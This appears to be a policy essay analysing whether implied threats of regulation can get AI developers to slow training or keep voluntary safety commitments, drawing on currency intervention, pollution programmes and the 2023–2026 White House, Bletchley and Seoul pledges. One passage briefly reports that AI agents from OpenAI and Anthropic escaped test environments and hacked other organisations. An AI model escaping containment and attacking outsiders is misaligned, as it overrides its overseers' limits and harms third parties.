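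Much therefore depends on whether h is small, which is hard for outsiders to tell because a developer that hopes to pull ahead while others slow down has reason to say it would slow down too, just like one that means it. For auditors and published safety frameworks, both g and h are probably small, and a joint statement has a good chance of working. For limits on training, h could be very large, because a developer that kept training while the others stopped could end up with the best model.

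### Numbers, visibility, speed and conviction

A joint statement can move an exchange rate without convincing every trader. Once enough dealers lower the price they will pay for dollars, even a trader who thinks the statement is nonsense has to sell at the lower price. But an AI developer that ignores such a statement can keep training exactly as before, even if others slow down, and its progress puts developers that hold back at a greater disadvantage.

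Unlike currency traders, the handful of AI companies can meet in one room. But the companies at the White House were all American. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt in training has to cover every country, and they think even a pact between the United States and China would probably gain only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. But a measure that is only a small burden, such as an audit, can do some good even if only a few companies adopt it.

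A government can check whether its statement about the dollar has worked by looking at the exchange rate at any time. Outsiders can see when an AI developer releases a model, but not what it is training or how thoroughly it has tested its models. The government is therefore less likely to catch a company that ignores it, which lowers p in the decision rule, and companies can't confirm that their rivals are complying, which lowers π.

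Scher and colleagues think monitors could observe training through its hardware, because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive specialised chips. Their draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have physical access. Better algorithms can make models more capable without more computing power, so the agreement would also restrict some research. These measures could probably detect any secret training run large enough to matter, but they would require a far more detailed agreement than a one-page statement.

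Traders can also respond far more quickly, and undo their response the next day if they were wrong. A developer can postpone a release within hours, but it plans its computing power years ahead. By November 2026, analysts at the bank UBS were already estimating that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data centre capacity due to be added in America in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

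Spending that a developer has already committed to makes restraint more expensive. Suppose a developer has signed contracts for $12 billion a year of computing power and uses a third of it for training. If it stops training for six months, it pays $2 billion for chips it isn't using, unless it can switch them to serving customers. In the earlier example, this would raise the direct cost of complying from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The expected penalty is only $1 billion, so the developer would refuse even if certain that all its rivals would comply. A threat made before the developer signs the contracts is more likely to work, because it can still order less.

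A developer can't easily undo a slowdown, so it also has a reason to delay the decision. If it waits a few months, it may learn whether the government is serious and what its rivals are doing, and it can often still comply then. If a trader waits for the same information, the price will already have moved.

Frankel's most important condition for successful intervention was that traders hold weak views about what the currency is worth. Developers meet this condition only in part. Several of their leaders publicly agree that AI is advancing too fast, so they may not need much persuading that restraint would be good. But they seem much more certain that somebody else will build the technology if they don't. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given this reason for xAI's part in the race. A joint statement would have to change what developers believe about one another, which a government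 can influence less than what they believe about its own plans.

### Investors and lenders

Although developers respond slowly, the people who finance them can respond within minutes, and they might pass the pressure on. In 2026, AI shares fell sharply on two occasions when investors came to expect less building. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, also had a very bad day in between, for a different reason:

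| Date in 2026 | News | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Heads of AI companies call for slower development | Nvidia 3.3%, ASML 6%, SoftBank about 13% |
| 29 October | Alphabet reports weaker growth than expected | Alphabet almost 13% |
| 5 November | Investors fear limits on data centres after Democratic election wins | Nvidia 9.3%, SpaceX 9.1%, Meta 4.0%, Alphabet 2.2% |

The September fall in AI stocks is the closest parallel to the Plaza announcement. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) links it to a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down. No company had yet cut its training. Trump dismissed the concerns as "a hoax", so investors had little reason to fear a government penalty. They seem to have thought that developers might slow down together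 without one.

SoftBank's shares may have fallen for another reason. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, and ifeng's *Asian AI and Chip Stocks Fall Together on Monday* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said the company would not go public in 2026. This would have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders even if they expected AI to advance as fast as ever.

On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5 percent. Investors feared closer scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the fall to the election alone. American shares had risen strongly the day after the vote (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). During that rally, investors sold shares in data-centre suppliers and small cloud companies,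 while some of the biggest technology companies gained. Weak earnings reports and higher interest rates were also hurting AI shares that autumn.

It is hard to know what the market would have done without the political news. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, addresses the same problem in studying Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT by comparing companies that were more and less exposed to the technology. A rough comparison for 5 November supports the AI explanation. The main index of chip makers fell 12 percent, while shares in makers of everyday consumer goods rose. But voters had also just approved restrictions on data centres in many places, so investors were reacting to more than a threat.

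Lenders became more nervous too. CoreWeave borrows heavily to rent out computing power for AI, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record of nearly 12.7 percent of the insured amount per year. If companies like CoreWeave can't borrow cheaply, they build less or charge more, and developers that rent from them have less computing power for training. A political threat could therefore slow AI development even if no developer chose to comply. Insurers could add to the pressure by raising premiums or refusing to cover some AI risks, though usually only when a policy came up for renewal.

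Longer-run evidence suggests that investors care about AI policy, but mainly about whether it is clear. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to build daily measures of news about four kinds of AI risk, then tests whether shares more sensitive to each kind earned higher returns. Only one measure showed a reliable link, with the most sensitive shares earning about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after allowing for other known influences on returns.

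Shen's system labels this measure "misinformation", but its peaks came mainly from news about AI policy, including the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary safety commitments. In Shen's interpretation, these shares do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it is uncertain, so investors want extra return for holding them. Kris Shen (2025) also argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that uncertainty about regulation raises the return investors require. An article by Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois's business school, describes research finding that shareholders looked favourably on American state and local laws against the misuse of AI.

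If investors dislike uncertainty more than rules, a threat makes raising money more expensive for AI companies as long as the threat stays vague. A company could try to end the uncertainty by complying. It could also lobby for a clear, lenient law or a promise of no law, and either might satisfy investors just as well.

Investors may even push developers away from restraint. Those who fear a penalty should welcome a company that avoids it by complying, but those who fear slower development itself should not, because complying slows development. In September, investors sold AI shares because developers talked about slowing down. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studied 29 releases of leading models and found that shares with more exposure to AI did better than those with less in the days around a release. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in value in one day for growing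 too slowly, compared with about $78 billion on 5 November (Rahman, 2026, *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*). The gap is only suggestive because the two pieces of news were not equally surprising, but an Alphabet executive would probably conclude that slow growth is the greater danger.

The pressure was also weakest on OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose behaviour mattered most, because neither had publicly traded shares on 5 November. Private companies still need money, but they don't face daily pressure from public shareholders. Altman had said in September that it would be unwise to go public then, "given everything happening with safety".

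### Hurrying ahead of a limit

The threat of a future limit gives companies a reason to do more of the restricted activity before the limit arrives. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made this argument about fossil fuels and called it the green paradox. Suppose an oil company can make a profit of $50 a barrel this year or $52.50 next year, and can earn 4 percent interest on its money. If it sells now and banks the profit, it will have $52 next year, so it does better to wait. Then the government announces a tax of $5 a barrel starting next year. Waiting would now bring only $47.50, so the company pumps the oil at once, and a policy meant to reduce emissions increases them for a year.

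If the government hinted that it would limit large training runs, an AI developer could respond similarly by starting its next big run early, especially if it expected the law to exempt existing models. It would then have a powerful model to sell for years, while rivals that had waited could not legally train one.

Chips and electricity limit how much a developer can increase its training in response to a threat. A developer that already uses all its computing power can't train twice as much. It can take chips away from serving customers or shorten the tests it runs before a release. Shorter testing would be the worst response from the government's point of view, because the threat would have made AI less safe in the meantime.

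The same threat should discourage investment that takes longer to pay off. A company that expects limits in 2028 has less reason to start building a data centre that will open that year, and investors seem to have reasoned this way in November 2026. A threat could therefore speed up training over the next few months and slow construction over the next few years. Which effect is larger depends on how much notice the government gives and how much spare computing power developers have.

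Currency traders who sell dollars ahead of an expected official sale help the government by bringing about the fall it wants sooner. With AI, the government has to prevent developers from rushing to train models before an expected limit, for example by announcing that any limit will also apply to models trained after the date of the announcement. But it can do this only if it specifies which models it means and from what date, and an implied threat leaves both open.

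## What makes an implied threat of regulation work

For decades, governments have used the prospect of a future law to get companies to make promises, mostly to reduce pollution. Large American factories have to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers can compare companies that made promises with companies that did not.

### What a company will agree to

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) sets out the basic theory. A company and a regulator negotiate over how much pollution the company will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law that forces a cut. A company that cares only about cost should accept any voluntary target that costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of complying with it multiplied by the chance that it passes.

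In an invented example, a law would make a company cut its factory's pollution by 10 units. Cutting voluntarily costs $1,000 times the square of the number of units, so 10 units would cost $100,000. Complying with the law would cost $125,000, a quarter more, because the law would also dictate the method. If the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, the company's expected cost without a deal is $62,500, which would cover a voluntary cut of 7.9 units. The regulator would expect an average cut of 5 units without a deal. If it cares only about that average, any voluntary target between 5 and 7.9 units would leave both sides better off.

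| Chance that the law passes | Least the regulator should accept (units) | Most the company should accept (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier version of the paper, reports that with a single company, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. A signed agreement is therefore poor evidence of a serious threat. The company generally promises a larger cut when a law is more likely. In the example, a law with a 5 percent chance of passing is enough to get a signature, but the company will promise at most a quarter of what the law would have required.

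Governments may also turn to voluntary agreements because they could not get a law passed. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models these agreements as weak tools that governments may use when political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible. In that case, companies know the government is unlikely to impose the tax if they refuse, so they have no reason to promise anything expensive.

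### One threat over a whole industry

When the same law threatens every company in an industry, each would prefer that the others prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will tax both factories if they miss that target. They can meet it by each cutting to 8 units, but if only one cuts, it has to go down to 6 because the other still emits 10.

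The table gives each factory's profit for this target and for two stricter ones. Dawson and Segerson work through the first two targets, and the third row is calculated with the same formulas.

| Target for total emissions | Both cut | One cuts alone | The other, which does nothing | Neither cuts and both pay the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | $96 | $84 | $100 | $64 |
| 12 units | $84 | $36 | $100 | $36 |
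| 10 units | $75 | $0 | $100 | $25 |

With a target of 16 units, a factory that expects the other to do nothing should still cut alone, because it earns $84 by cutting and $64 by paying the tax. The industry then meets the target, though one factory makes the whole cut. With a target of 12, cutting alone is no better than paying the tax, so the agreement may collapse. With a target of 10, each factory earns more by refusing to cut, whatever the other does, so both end up with $25 when they could have had $75 by cutting together. The tax needed to meet the target rises from $4 to $10 a unit across the three cases, so even a harsher threat fails once the target is demanding enough.

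A careful AI developer can't make up for a careless rival the way one factory can make up for another by cutting twice as much. A government that needs every developer to comply could instead announce that it will legislate if any one of them fails. Under such a threat, each factory in the first row of the table would know that its own refusal would bring the tax and reduce its profit from $96 to $64. Neither could gain by leaving the work to the other, though each would still have to trust the other to comply. But the government would have to define failure precisely.

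### Pollution promises without a threat

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. It wrote first to the 600 largest polluters and later to thousands more companies, and roughly 1,300 agreed. This 33/50 programme had clear targets but hardly any threat behind it. The EPA told companies it would not penalise them for staying out or for missing the targets after joining. Companies that succeeded got certificates and good publicity.

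The EPA announced that it had met the 50 percent goal a year early. But it measured from 1988, three years before the programme began, so some of the fall came before the programme. Companies that never joined also made cuts, averaging 38 percent against 51 percent for members, according to EPA figures cited in *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016). On a simple comparison, only 13 of the 51 points can be attributed to the programme, and companies that joined may have been planning larger cuts anyway.

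Researchers who have tried to correct for this disagree. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA, and it made no difference to how much they cut. This is a good test of whether a plant's own promise mattered, but it would miss any cuts that head office ordered at every plant. Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants and compared members with non-members. They estimate that the programme reduced members' emissions of the 17 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, by as much as 66 percent while it ran and by a further 20 to 30 percent between 1996 and 2013. They think members had invested in cleaner methods that they had no reason to abandon when the programme ended.

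The programme may also have offered more than certificates. The EPA had promised to treat members and non-members alike, but Innes and Sam (2008) found that regulators rewarded members with lighter scrutiny. If companies expected this, they made some of the cuts in exchange for that lighter scrutiny.

The chemical industry's own programme did worse. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry's American trade association responded with management codes called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt the codes, but for years nobody outside the industry checked whether they followed them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox concluded that such a programme is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that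 the study covered about 1,500 companies, and that members reduced pollution more slowly than the rest of the industry.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study of 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. After accounting for companies' choice of whether to join, they estimate that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. One plausible reason is that membership reassured the public and regulators whether or not a company changed anything, so it could relieve the pressure to clean up. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the chemical industry used voluntary action to discourage new regulation. In 2005 Responsible Care began to require every member to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification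 and Self-Regulation*.

### A threatened rule that never came

Metal finishers, which plate and coat metal parts, faced both a voluntary programme and a threatened rule. In 1995 the EPA proposed strict limits on metals and other pollutants in their waste water. While that proposal was pending, the agency launched the Strategic Goals Program, whose members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, such as halving their water use and their releases of metals. The EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001, but exempted the industry in 2003 after calculating that the rule would close half of the small shops that finish metal for other companies.

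Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, tracked 199 plants through this period, 65 of them members. Average air emissions fell by 49 percent between 1995 and 2003. Members' emissions fell by only 7 percent and non-members' by 56 percent, but the non-members included a few very large polluters with much more to cut. After adjusting for such differences, they found that membership had little or no effect over the whole period, though members did better than non-members in the later years. The threatened rule coincided with cuts by both groups.

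This looks like strong evidence that an unused threat can work, but the measure has a weakness. It was the share of each plant's emissions that came from chemicals the rule would have covered, so a plant that dropped one of those chemicals for a cheaper substitute would have appeared to respond to the threat. Still, the threat was believable because the EPA had published a draft rule, had insisted in 2001 that leaving the industry out would be inappropriate, and had the legal power to issue the final rule.

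The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists features that successful programmes tend to share, including pressure from regulators or campaigners, clear and impartial evaluation, and outside checks. The pollution cases suggest that these features depend on one another. The 33/50 programme had numerical targets and public yearly data on toxic releases, so anyone could see which members had failed, but nobody had a reason to punish them. Early Responsible Care had no outside checks, so a regulator that wanted to punish failure would have struggled to find it. AI developers publish nothing comparable to the yearly data on toxic releases.

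### Steel prices in April 1962

Pollution programmes took years, but President Kennedy got American steel companies to reverse a price increase in three days. The steelworkers' union had just accepted a modest contract, which the administration had encouraged so that steel prices would not have to rise. On 10 April 1962, US Steel's chairman, Roger Blough, told Kennedy that the company was raising its prices by about $6 a ton, or 3.5 percent. Several other large producers followed the next day.

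Kennedy called the increases "a wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest". The Justice Department began investigating whether the companies had fixed prices, and the Defense Department started moving its orders to producers that had not raised their prices. On 13 April, Inland Steel announced it would keep its old prices. Bethlehem Steel withdrew its increase that day, and US Steel did the same within hours.

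Kennedy had no power to set steel prices, but the government could already investigate companies and choose its suppliers, and it immediately began doing both. It could also check whether the companies had complied, because they announced their prices. Customers could buy much the same steel from Inland for less, so every company that held its price down made it more expensive for US Steel to keep its own price up. This competition probably did as much as Kennedy's anger to produce such a quick result. By contrast, an AI developer that holds back loses customers to its rivals, and anyone who uses the steel case as a model for AI has to account for this difference.

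The effect on prices was temporary. In April 1963 steel companies raised prices on selected products, and this time Kennedy let them.

### The case for vague threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threatening an industry can be better than making rules for it. His argument applies to industries that are changing rapidly, such as those built on a new technology, where the facts are still unclear. A regulator that writes detailed rules at that stage may fix the wrong problem and be stuck with the result. If the regulator does nothing, harmful practices may become normal. A threat is quick to make and easy to change as the regulator learns more. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in settled industries, where a regulator knows enough to write a proper rule.

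Frontier AI fits Wu's description about as well as any industry could. For example, a limit on computing power might soon be out of date as algorithms improve. But Wu writes about agencies, which can usually turn a threat into a rule if companies ignore it. Congress has not given any federal agency general power to set safety rules for AI models, so an American official who threatens such rules is mostly predicting what Congress will do.

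Brito (2014), replying to Wu in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Public Policy*, objects to agencies making policy through "completely unenforceable threats". To make a rule, an American agency normally has to publish a draft, consider public comments and defend the result in court if somebody sues. An agency that only hints at a rule avoids all of this. A company that gives in has no rule to challenge, and the public may never learn what the agency asked for or why.

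Some threats are also illegal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Threatening a developer over which political opinions its chatbot may express could violate this rule, but threatening to make it test its models for dangerous capabilities probably would not.

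Wu's approach also encourages agencies to bluff. An agency that hints at something it can't lawfully do will get its way only until a company refuses, and then its other threats will be less convincing too. Large AI developers have the lawyers to work out which threats are empty, so bluffing is riskier against them than it would have been against a small metal finisher.

Wu makes a good case for keeping the content of a future rule open while the facts are uncertain, but that doesn't mean the government should also be vague about whether it will act. The EPA changed the details of its metal-finishing rule between 1995 and 2001, but throughout those years the companies could see a draft and knew the EPA had the power to adopt it.

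### The powers behind AI pledges in December 2026

Governments already have several ways to penalise an AI developer:

| Power | What triggers it | What a developer can face |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaking its transparency or risk rules for general-purpose models | A fine of 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on selling the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish a safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
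| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Failing to publish a safety framework or to report a serious incident within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | A compulsory independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Federal purchasing | An agency's choice of another supplier, or serious misconduct | Lost contracts, or a ban on new ones that usually lasts up to three years |
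| Export controls | Sending controlled chips or technology abroad without a licence | For a wilful violation, a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison, and loss of the right to export |

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the earlier example of a developer's decision, hiring an outside auditor cost $20 million. A developer that considered only the fine would rather pay the $1 million than hire the auditor, even if it were certain to be caught. It might still comply to avoid bad publicity or repeated violations.

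SB 53 matters more for making some voluntary commitments enforceable. California can now fine a large developer for breaking promises in the safety framework that the developer itself wrote and published. The drawback is that a developer can protect itself by promising less, or by making its promises too vague for anyone to prove it broke them.

The European fine is much larger. A developer with yearly sales of $40 billion could have to pay $1.2 billion. By the same decision rule, a 2 percent chance of that fine would be enough to make it hire the $20 million auditor. But if a long delay to a model cost it $500 million, the chance of a fine would have to be over 40 percent to make it delay, even if its rivals delayed theirs too. Being shut out of the European market could be worse than any fine. If the developer made a fifth of its sales in Europe, it would lose $8 billion in sales a year.

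### How likely governments are to use them

The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, seems closest to acting. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In October, the Commission asked the two companies for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of its new powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

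Opening an investigation is much easier than imposing a fine. The AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. The Commission is also slow. It opened a case against the social network X under its online platforms law in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore likely within months, but a fine before 2028 is less likely than not. A ban on either company's models is very unlikely because it would also hurt European businesses that depend on them.

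Even a successful case would punish poor risk management without directly limiting how fast a company trains its next model, and the same is true of the state laws. California could plausibly fine a developer for a missing document or a late incident report, since these are easy to prove. New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their laws in December 2026, but the laws had start dates, so developers knew when they had to be ready. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York had opened registration for large developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

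Purchasing is the quickest federal power because an agency can move an order to another supplier without waiting for Congress, as the Defense Department did in 1962. But an administration can use that power for its own purposes. President Trump had dismissed the industry's safety warnings, so developers had little reason to expect him to take contracts away from a company for moving too fast. Export controls have even less to do with whether developers keep their safety promises. They restrict where chips and technology can go, which matters greatly to Nvidia, but a developer that trains its models in the United States can ignore every safety promise it has made without violating export controls.

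### The fight over state laws

State penalties depend on state AI laws surviving, and the federal government has been trying to stop those laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that Trump ordered a crackdown on them in December 2025. The order was also a threat meant to change behaviour, and it mostly failed. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly passing such laws six months later. Illinois enacted its audit law the month after that.

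The states had good reason to doubt the threat. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law alone (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The administration can sue or withhold some federal money, but only an act of Congress can override the states across the board.

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the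 269-page draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

The November elections changed the odds again, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a national standard and tougher oversight but not end the mixture of state laws. Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. A federal law much stricter than the industry wants is therefore unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029. A compromise like the June draft has a better chance because it offers something to each side.

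Such a compromise would reward some developers. The Cato Institute article describes how Alcoa, an aluminium company, cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5 percent below their 1990 level and then supported a compulsory climate law, provided it gave credit for past cuts. An AI developer that already pays for audits might likewise welcome a law that required them of its rivals and replaced several state laws.

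## Government declarations and company pledges on AI, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangers such as help with biological weapons (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The remaining commitments were to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change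 and cancer.

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so they placed no obligations on a company that stayed behind its leading rivals. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

The threat behind the commitments was an executive order and, later, a law. Biden issued the order on 30 October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. The companies that signed therefore still faced the order, though they may have hoped to influence its contents. Congress never passed a general AI law. The companies had said they meant to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so most arguably still stand.

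### How well the companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws. The team searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for an item if these showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

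The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 items out of 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the search ended.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen got no points, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The higher figure is impossible, because the average would be only 21 percent even if the other five companies had each earned two of the three points. The low scores have partly innocent explanations, since some of these companies hardly develop models of their own, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret.

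The next lowest score, 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to excuse, because a reward only works if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest score, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce either and usually got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent.

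Wang and colleagues may have scored the companies too harshly, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments and may have kept others without saying so. The scores may also have been too generous, because a company got credit for a helpful step even if it acted against the commitment elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The White House had not set up a system to monitor the companies, so a company that quietly ignored a commitment ran almost no risk of a penalty.

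The scores don't show how much the commitments changed what the companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies with their own earlier conduct or with companies that never signed. All sixteen companies, for example, published what their models could do, but they needed to do that anyway to sell the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. The same problem arose with the American 33/50 pollution programme, whose members may already have been planning larger cuts.

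### Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that its developers had a special responsibility to prevent it, but set no rules and threatened no penalty. Four leading developers also agreed at the summit to let the British government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. According to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four had not yet given that access by late April 2024. By the end of 2024, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the institute's American counterpart direct access to their models.

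Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more had joined by the following February. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists companies besides the leading American developers, including Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China.

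The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Unlike most of the White House commitments, this one had a deadline, and anyone could check whether the document existed.

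The British government made no threat. When Computer Weekly asked when it would push for compulsory rules, officials answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired the summit's scientific report, said that regulation would have to follow. Companies that did nothing faced a greater risk from the European Union, which was completing its AI Act that spring. By the time the frameworks were due, a draft code of practice for the Act also called for such a framework, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes.

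### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework by about the deadline, though one or two may have been a few weeks late. The other eight had not published one by the end of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the twelve as of March 2025, the month after the Paris summit (METR, 2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In December, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve.

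Of the other eight, only IBM and Samsung had done anything. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. The remaining six were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Mistral and Zhipu (by then renamed Z.ai) still had no published framework, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

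These companies could ignore the promise because the governments that had announced the commitments did not punish anyone for missing the deadline. Some laggards also had little to write about. Inflection, for example, was unlikely to build the advanced models whose risks it promised to control, because its founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before it signed.

Mistral and Z.ai don't have that excuse, because both kept developing models. Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to give the European regulator a framework, so it may have written one that the public has not seen. That would suggest that the regulator's demand had more effect than the promise made in Seoul. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but his company had still not published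 the framework it had promised in Seoul seventeen months earlier.

The agreement didn't collapse when some companies lagged behind. Publishing a framework, like hiring an auditor, puts a company at little disadvantage even if its rivals don't do the same, so Microsoft had no reason to wait for Mistral.

### Would they have written the frameworks anyway?

Three of the first sixteen signatories already had a detailed framework when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI had followed in December. The Seoul summit cannot be credited with these two frameworks, and it took the idea partly from them. Google DeepMind's case is less clear, because it published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. It may have hurried to publish in time for the summit, just as a trader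 may sell dollars before an announcement everyone expects.

The other nine companies published their first frameworks after the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, within about a week of the deadline, which would be unlikely if they were acting for unrelated reasons. The commitments therefore clearly affected when some of these companies published. They probably also affected whether a few published at all, although all nine might eventually have done so without Seoul, since Anthropic and OpenAI had set an example and the EU was drafting its code. The timing is stronger evidence of an effect than Wang and colleagues' scores provide for the White House commitments.

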